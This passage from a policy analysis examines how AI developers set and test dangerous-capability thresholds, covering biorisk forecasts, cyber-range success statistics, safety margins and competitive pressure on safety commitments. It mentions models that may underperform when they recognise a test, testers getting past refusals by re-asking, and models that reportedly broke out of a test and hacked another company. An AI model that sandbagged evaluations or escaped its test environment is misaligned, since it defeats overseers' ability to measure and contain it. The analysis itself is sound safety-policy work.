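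The risk rises less than the number of capable people because trained laboratory biologists account for most of the initial risk, and Righetti assumes newly capable people are less likely to try. The added harm is 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. But the 90% interval for the new annual risk runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is no higher than the central estimate without AI.

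Righetti also finds that capability and willingness multiply each other's effects. If 10% of science graduates could make the virus and nothing else changed, Righetti's model would give fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If one graduate in a million also tried each year, the figure would be more than 100,000. An uplift trial can measure how many people succeed in a laboratory, but not how many more would want to try because AI had made it easier.

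Six experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave similar estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had already read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

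The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if developers also kept weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. So they, too, thought the same capability could be several times more dangerous under some conditions than others.

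A later survey came closer to a dose-response curve. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts about Active Site's trial before they knew the results. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5% did. After the respondents learned this, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated what the risk would be given different results from a future trial.

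| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The risk rises steadily, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success. If the relationship is linear, there is no natural boundary between safe and dangerous uplift in this range. A threshold would then have to mark how much risk people will accept, as radiation limits do.

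Three median opinions are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, however, and the two surveys are hard to reconcile. AI had already matched the virologists when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, so the earlier experts' answers would suggest a risk of about 1.5%, but the median respondent gave 0.3%. The surveys asked different people slightly different questions, but it also seems likely that matching virologists on a test turned out to be less alarming than experts had expected. A developer that had used the earlier forecast to set a threshold might have overestimated the risk fivefold.

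### A trigger based on the speed of progress

Automated AI research doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm, so there is no obvious *h* to put in the formula. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a threshold based on how fast a developer's models are improving:

1. Score the developer's leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
2. Calculate the normal pace from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the period moved forward each year, faster progress would raise the baseline and hide the acceleration.
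3. Compare the newest model with one that the same developer released at least three months earlier, and divide the gain in score by the time between them.
4. The developer has crossed the threshold if this pace is at least five times the normal one.

Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the normal pace of progress, sustained for a year, which gives one extra year of progress. OpenAI's policy sets it at five times the normal pace for "several months". If "several" means three, the company makes 15 months of progress in three months, which is also one extra year. Google's policy says "substantially accelerating", which is vague enough to fit either threshold. Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's threshold because it takes more advanced capabilities to reach, so every developer should be able to accept it as a minimum.

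They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the pace was about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's normal pace, calculated from two earlier models, was about 16.4 points a year, which makes the ratio between the two paces 2.7, well short of five.

Outsiders can check this threshold if the scores are public, which is a large advantage over a company's private forecasts. But they can't tell from the scores whether AI caused the acceleration or the developer bought more computers. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. And the rule measures only past progress, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help.

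The larger flaw is that the rule ignores slower acceleration, however long it lasts. A developer that worked at three times the normal pace for a year would make two extra years of progress, twice as much as the rule is meant to catch, and never cross the threshold. A limit on total extra progress would catch both fast and slow acceleration, as a dose limit does for ash. By that measure, Anthropic gained about seven extra months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, more than half of the extra year that the two companies' thresholds represent.

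## How sure can anyone be that a model is above or below the line?

There are three gaps between a model's test score and the harm people worry about. The score may misstate what the model can do. A capable model may give people little real-world uplift because something else is holding them back. And the same uplift may lead to a lot of harm or very little, depending on who wants to use it and how well others can defend themselves.

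Better testing narrows only the gap between score and ability. Cyber tests provide the clearest data on how wide that gap is.

### Ten attacks on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and tests whether a model can break into them by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them.

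No publicly released model had finished all 32 until April 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

Mythos Preview's score is three times as high, but ten runs are too few to estimate a model's true success rate precisely. That rate is the share of runs the model would complete if testers could repeat the test forever. For two successes in ten, the exact (or Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the rate is, runs from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate were at the upper end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two successes or fewer, and the lower end is the rate that gives the same chance of two or more.

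| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

If a threshold were set at a 40% success rate, Mythos Preview would score above it and GPT-5.5 below it, but either model's true success rate could be on the other side. It is also uncertain which model is more capable. If two equally capable models completed eight of 20 runs between them, chance alone would split the successes six to two or more unevenly about 17% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives GPT-5.5 three successes in ten, the same score as an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

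### How many failures are enough?

Anterola and colleagues list three models that never completed the range as having success rates below 5%, but 10 or 15 failures per model are too few to establish that. A model with a 5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row (0.95 to the tenth power).

To rule out a success rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers need *n* straight failures, where

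(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For a 5% success rate, *n* is 59. For a 1% success rate, it is 299.

Cost is a minor obstacle. AISI estimates that a full-length run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000 and 299 about $25,000. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This saves money, but testers should fix the stopping rule beforehand, or a developer could stop when the results look favorable.

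Getting enough different tests is harder. A model that fails fifty-nine times on one network may only be getting stuck at one awkward step, which another network might not have. AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

### A trigger that one lucky run can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that takes effect once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero". They define this as the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval being above zero for a number of runs that the testers fix in advance, so that the outcome won't depend on a single noisy run.

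But it still does. With one success in *n* runs, the lower end of the interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

which is above zero however large *n* is. One success in ten gives a lower end of 0.25%, and one in a thousand gives 0.0025%. This makes sense, because a model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed at all. The rule is therefore just a more complicated way of requiring at least one success.

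A model's chance of setting off the trigger depends heavily on the number of runs.

| True success rate | Chance of a success in 10 runs | In 59 runs | In 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A developer that would rather not cross the threshold therefore has a reason to choose few runs. Fixing the number in advance prevents it from ending the test early, but not from planning a short one.

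There is a good case for a trigger this sensitive, as attackers can try again too. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs about $1,700 per success, which is little for a criminal who hopes to extort millions. (Real attackers may not get 20 attempts, because a failed one can alert the defenders.)

If the aim is to tolerate one lucky run, a better rule would use the *upper* end of the interval. A model would count as over the line unless testers could show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate was below 5%. It could pass with no successes in 59 runs, or with at most one in 93. Ten runs would be too few for any model to pass, which would give developers a reason to test more. The benchmark dose used in toxicology rewards larger studies in the same way.

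### Budgets and effort

A model's score also depends on elicitation, particularly how many tokens testers let it use. Anterola and colleagues report that performance on The Last Ones improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. AISI expects further gains beyond 100 million, especially for recent models. Ten failures at 100 million tokens are therefore evidence only about what the model can do for $85, and a well-funded attacker could spend much more.

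AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and when AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. AISI keeps the cap because recent models succeed so often without it that the tasks no longer distinguish between them.

That is a good reason to use a cap when tracking progress, but not when deciding whether a model needs safeguards. Developers need two tests, one with a fixed budget for comparing models and another with the best available tools and a generous budget for deciding on safeguards. For the second, it may be better to set the budget in dollars than in tokens, because token prices differ so much between models. AISI calculates that 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights.

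Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises testers to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that declines to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Extra runs don't help if a model recognises the test and underperforms, because every run has the same bias. Even 299 straight failures would then be no evidence that the model can't do the task. Testers can make tests more realistic, train the model further on similar tasks, or check whether it scores oddly low compared with weaker models, but none of these methods is certain to work.

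Tests can also overstate a model's capability, for example if the training data contained the answers, but testers can often find such errors by examining the successful runs. It is much harder to show from a failed run that the model could not have done better. A margin for testing error should therefore mostly protect against scores that are too low.

### What the cyber ranges leave out

A model that can break into a simulated network may still fail against a real one. One simulated network, The Last Ones, has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

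AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is more realistic. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

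AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limitations. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

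The missing security team matters because models may have improved least at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, but success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI considers its own results evidence that the model can carry out a new attack on a hardened target, which is one of OpenAI's criteria for the Critical level. Both findings may be correct, since the two organisations tested different systems. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what counts as "hardened", and competent evaluators can evidently disagree about whether a model has met that threshold.

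### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on uplift in biology is Active Site's randomised trial. Only about 6% of the novices in it completed the core laboratory tasks, with no clear difference between those who had AI and those who didn't. The novices, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to try to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

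*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

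The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%.

The trial could also overstate or understate the uplift a real attacker would get. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, whereas a determined attacker might use the models better.

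Large trials are too slow to run for every model. METR (2026) estimates that this one cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for over a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, the models it had tested were no longer the best available.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check how well quicker tests predict real uplift. Developers would rely on the quicker tests in between. This is sensible for a model behind an interface, because the developer can still tighten its safeguards if a trial shows too much uplift, but it doesn't work for published weights.

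### From uplift to harm

Even a perfect laboratory trial would not show how much harm the uplift will cause. The only estimates of that harm are forecasts, such as those Parry and colleagues collected.

Better capability tests can remove only part of this uncertainty. Suppose a developer multiplies estimates of ability, uplift and harm, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about seven (3 to the power √3). Perfect capability tests would reduce that only to about five (3 to the power √2).

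A capability threshold rests on guesses about what level is dangerous, so evaluators may be very sure that a model is below the threshold and still not know whether it is safe.

### When tests cannot rule it out

Developers have responded to inconclusive tests by changing what the tests have to show. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included weapons filters and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic had been able to rule out that its earlier models were over the threshold for these safeguards. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied them without having concluded that the model was over the threshold.

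Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that participants in Active Site's trial could use, with no classifiers to block their questions. The trial doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right, because AI may have made a negligible difference or more than doubled the chance of success. If Anthropic had waited nine months for the results, it still wouldn't have known. This is a strong argument for adding safeguards before the evidence is in, at least when they are not too burdensome.

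OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model was Critical for cybersecurity. Within weeks, further testing convinced the company that Astra was Critical.

A "cannot rule out" rule is weak because no test can rule out every possibility. Even 299 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of one in a thousand. Unless the developer specifies what it has to rule out, such as a 5% success rate at a given budget, the rule applies either to every model or to whichever ones worry the company. METR notes that biology benchmarks used to provide clear evidence that models were below the line, because models did worse than experts. Models now do better than experts on most of these benchmarks, so the benchmarks can't show that a new frontier model is below the line. They might still show this for a weaker model if it scores lower than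 one already known to be safe.

A rule that applies to nearly every frontier model is acceptable if it requires only weapons filters and good security. It would be much harder to defend if each inconclusive test meant stopping development, so a developer should want stronger evidence before taking the most disruptive measures.

Precaution also requires safeguards that are ready to use. METR thinks recent filters against weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that starts building safeguards only after an inconclusive test will have to delay the release or go ahead without them.

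### How large should the margin be?

Developers can't divide capability by 100, as toxicologists do with a dose, so they have to build in a safety margin by treating an easier test, or a lower score on the same test, as a warning. Google, for example, sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. Whether that leaves enough room depends on how far capability rises before the next assessment.

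The Last Ones shows how this can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 16 in February 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged 22, and both finished the whole attack in some runs. An alert set at an average of 15 steps would have given two months' warning of the first full completions, but one set at 20 would have given none, because the first models to reach that average were also the first to finish the attack.

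The jump on Zero Energy is much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical at the start of September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth). GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12. The 95% intervals for the two Astra models' success rates start at 72% and 74%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the jump, though it might explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The real jump may be smaller, since AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. But a developer that had set its alert at one success in ten on this range would have had no warning of the jump.

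AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If the test's designers misjudged the next jump in capability, developers should not assume they can predict such jumps.

On Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, which makes the same jump look tiny. Progress is hard to see on a test when the older model already scores near the top, and an all-or-nothing test may show no progress until a model is already dangerous. An alert works best on a test where current models score in the middle. Completing The Last Ones would have been a reasonable alert for the ability to break into something like Zero Energy, and it would have gone off in April, about five months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

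The margin can be treated as a length of time that has to cover the wait until the next test plus the time needed to prepare safeguards. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs four months to build a safeguard. Its margin then has to cover seven months of progress. AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over seven months, the length would grow 1.8-fold at the slower pace and 2.8-fold at the faster one.

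If the developer feared a model that could reliably complete 40-hour tasks, it would have set its alert at about 22 hours in November and about 14 hours in February. Both levels would have been hard to use, because the longest task in AISI's collection takes 12 hours. Both might also have been too high, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. A margin based on the average pace will be too small whenever progress speeds up, so the margin should be at least as large as the biggest recent jump between models, plus an allowance for testing error.

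A margin that wide will catch many harmless models. The alternative is to test more often, including during training, so that the jumps between tests are smaller. Even versions of the same model can differ in ability. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, although no model had completed that range before. A developer that tests several versions may see an ability emerging while there is still time to prepare.

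Outside testers often get access much later than that. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model and published its own safety report on 17 November. The four days between the end of AISI's testing and the launch may be long enough to change who gets access to the model, but not to build a new safeguard.

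## What do commercial and competitive pressures do to a threshold?

Pressure from waiting customers and rival launches can affect where a developer sets a threshold, how it interprets a test, which safeguards it accepts as sufficient, and whether it keeps a rule that has become expensive. Anthropic has cited competition as a reason for giving up a rule. The evidence about safeguards is weaker, and no documented case shows that pressure moved a capability threshold or changed how a developer interpreted a test. Motives are as hard to establish here as they were in 2010, when regulators chose a volcanic ash limit for flights while airlines were losing money every day.

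### Where the line is drawn

Developers have loosened some of their thresholds. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and later decided that the original level didn't justify the stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, including its use for disinformation, under its framework and left it to other measures such as its usage policies. Critics attacked the change in *Fortune* (2025).

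Both changes saved work, but that doesn't show that pressure caused them. A threshold that began as a guess should sometimes move. Anthropic also added thresholds, for AI research in October 2024 and for help to moderately well-funded state weapons programmes in March 2025, which is hard to explain if the company only wanted less work.

Pressure could also influence where a developer first sets a threshold, when there is no earlier version to compare it with. A developer that knows roughly what next year's model will be able to do can set the threshold just above that level.

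### How a test is read

Commercial pressure can more easily affect how test results are interpreted, because developers mostly do this in private. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Both omissions make a model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that they had hidden much capability. Underestimating a model suits a company that wants to release it, but a hurried team could make the same mistakes without a commercial motive.

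By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed its AI research threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that less would depend on that judgement.

OpenAI's reading of the Astra tests went against its commercial interest. The company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level and announced this within a day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

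The public record is biased because companies have little reason to publish cases in which a worried evaluator was overruled. Outside assessors might find these cases if they can talk to staff and see unpublished results. In November 2026, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began assessments inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out their rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The arrangement is voluntary, so it offers less protection than a legal right of access would.

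### Which safeguards are enough

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help novices make biological weapons. The standard already did not cover attacks by the most skilled "state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new version did not cover attacks by any state-compromised insiders, or by sophisticated insiders acting without a government. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

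Anthropic defended the change on its merits. Its main fear was that many people would use a model without its filters, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so those employees made little difference to the risk.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the argument from small numbers is weak. A single thief could publish the weights, and Anthropic could not recall them, whereas it can repair a filter. The timing also looks bad, because without the change the company would have had to meet the broader standard within days. But Anthropic didn't mention the launch or the cost of complying in the change log, so any commercial motive is an inference.

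OpenAI's framework left much of the decision about Astra to judgement. On 7 August 2026 the company could not rule out that the model was Critical, and by 1 September it believed its safeguards were sufficient for release. According to OpenAI, Astra now refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters would stop some of the requests that the model did not refuse.

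That is a large improvement in a model's behaviour, but *Path to Astra* doesn't specify what figure would have been too low. In 2025, a review titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework for including almost nothing on how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Without such a standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI took 25 days because its engineers worked quickly or because it was in a hurry to launch. In its favour, the company limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and expected the safeguards to hinder customers more than it ultimately wanted.

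### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework openly allows competition to affect its safeguards. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI announced this clause with version 2 of the framework, which it was still using in September 2026.

The company attached four conditions. It would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". It didn't invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

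A sensible argument for this is that attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse. If one developer offers a dangerous ability with no protection, another developer's filters may mostly inconvenience honest users. Those filters are then as burdensome as before but prevent less harm.

The danger is that every developer can use the same reasoning. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer could then cite both to justify relaxing its own safeguards. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once the rival's model is available, each further relaxation adds only a little risk. Requiring OpenAI to get an outsider's agreement before using the clause would help more.

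Anthropic's policy also includes commitments that depend on competitors, but they specify when Anthropic will be stricter. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that cross the policy's AI research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close to an equally capable model | Will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ordinary requirements apply |
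| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary | Ordinary requirements apply |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Makes no specific promise to delay | May relax its requirements, subject to the four conditions |

Competitive pressure is probably strongest in the last row, where neither company promises to wait. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do, but it promises to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no rival is close, or "strong evidence" that all close rivals are careful. It concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell. Since developers keep their unreleased models secret, these promises may rarely take effect.

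### Giving up the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors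 are blazing ahead".

This is the clearest case of competition undoing an AI safety rule, but the rule had not yet forced Anthropic to stop. The company wrote that the situation it feared, pausing alone while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". It may not have been far off, because Anthropic already found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

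In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Another critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens.

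Anthropic replies that it still takes safety measures, in a form it can keep to. It now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals, and grades its own progress toward those goals. It also remains free to pause, as it did with general releases in November.

A lone pause might achieve little if rivals carried on, but Anthropic could have foreseen that just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. People relied on the promise because it was supposed to hold even when holding back became expensive. The November pause is evidence that a company can hold back without being obliged to, but not evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival launched a much better model next month.

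### What it costs to hold back

Developers have published few figures on the resources that caution requires. The most specific is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After its models broke out of a test and hacked another company, OpenAI expanded the automated systems that monitor models for dangerous behaviour. It estimates that these systems add roughly 20% to the inference compute they monitor (the computing power used to run the models), though the figure varies a lot between tasks.

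*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that a fifth of the computing power goes to monitoring, but that figure is too high. If a task needs 100 units of computing power and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses 20 of 120 units, or about 17%. The share of OpenAI's total computing power is smaller still, because not all of it goes to monitored work. If monitored tasks made up 40% of the company's computing before the change, monitoring would add 8% to the earlier total (0.2 × 40%).

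Delay may be a greater burden than monitoring. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. OpenAI said the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that, in a later post, the company described its pause in training and testing its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage.

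Neither statement quantifies the loss. A company also has reasons to stress how much a pause costs it, since a costly pause looks more sincere and strengthens the case for making rivals pause too. Still, weeks of delay very likely cost something when several companies release new models every few months.

### Should the cost count?

One view is that thresholds should take cost into account because developers will abandon a rule they can't afford. A modest safeguard that every company keeps may prevent more harm than a strict one that companies drop as soon as it applies. Expensive safeguards can also drive customers to a less careful rival. Radiation regulators accepted similar reasoning when they asked plants to keep doses as low as *reasonably* achievable, rather than as low as possible.

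The opposing answer is that what a company can afford has no necessary connection with what is dangerous. A filter that costs almost nothing may stop only one attacker in ten. American regulators based the limit on benzene in workplace air on what was feasible for industry, and still expected some workers to die of leukaemia. In AI, what is feasible also depends on competition, because a company that could easily accept a three-month delay when it was a year ahead may think the same delay impossible when it is a month behind.

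Part of the disagreement is about whose costs to count. Suppose two developers each need three more months to finish a safeguard. Without it, each developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, an expected harm of $500 million. If both wait, each loses $100 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses another $900 million in business to its competitor.

| | Cost to those who wait | Expected harm prevented |
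|---|---|---|
| One developer waits | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Both wait | $200 million in total | $1 billion |

A developer that counts all its own losses won't wait alone. But the rival receives the $900 million, so the cost to society is closer to the $100 million of delayed use. By that measure, even waiting alone would be worthwhile. This is a reason for regulators to ignore lost market share when they decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

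The argument fails if attackers switch to the unprotected model. In the extreme case, a company that waits alone prevents no harm and loses customers to the less careful company. Anthropic makes essentially this argument for version 3.0. How far it is true depends on how similar the two models are, and the developers should have to demonstrate that similarity.

Developers can therefore consider cost when they choose between safeguards and decide how much risk to accept, but not when they interpret test results. Expensive safeguards don't make a model less capable, and a developer that can't afford them should say so openly instead of concluding that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its own plans in its current policy alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap between the two is a rough public measure of how much safety Anthropic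 thinks it can't provide alone.

### Rules for everyone

The obvious remedy for a race is a rule that applies to all competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of that automation.

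Common minimum thresholds, such as those proposed by Anterola and colleagues, would stop a developer from gaining an advantage by setting a much higher threshold than everyone else. But if every company has to agree, the most permissive one has the most influence. For example, the minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose for automated AI research is OpenAI's fivefold acceleration, not Anthropic's stricter doubling. Stricter developers may also face pressure to relax their rules to match the minimum.

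OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as people became more capable and as confidence in safety grew. At each new threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be whether people can monitor the model well enough.

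OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Outsiders could compare developers on this measure if everyone used the same text and allowed for differences in how models divide it into tokens.

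A model's skill at predicting ordinary text is a doubtful proxy for danger. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August, can make a model much better at hacking without improving that skill. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the proposal also leaves the first threshold and the monitoring test undefined. Until developers agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause, each can support the idea without giving anything up.

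Agreement among developers will be difficult. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on one. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The companies want an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere, because an agreement to slow down would also spare the leading developers some of the expense of competing and could make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

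### A government hazard scale

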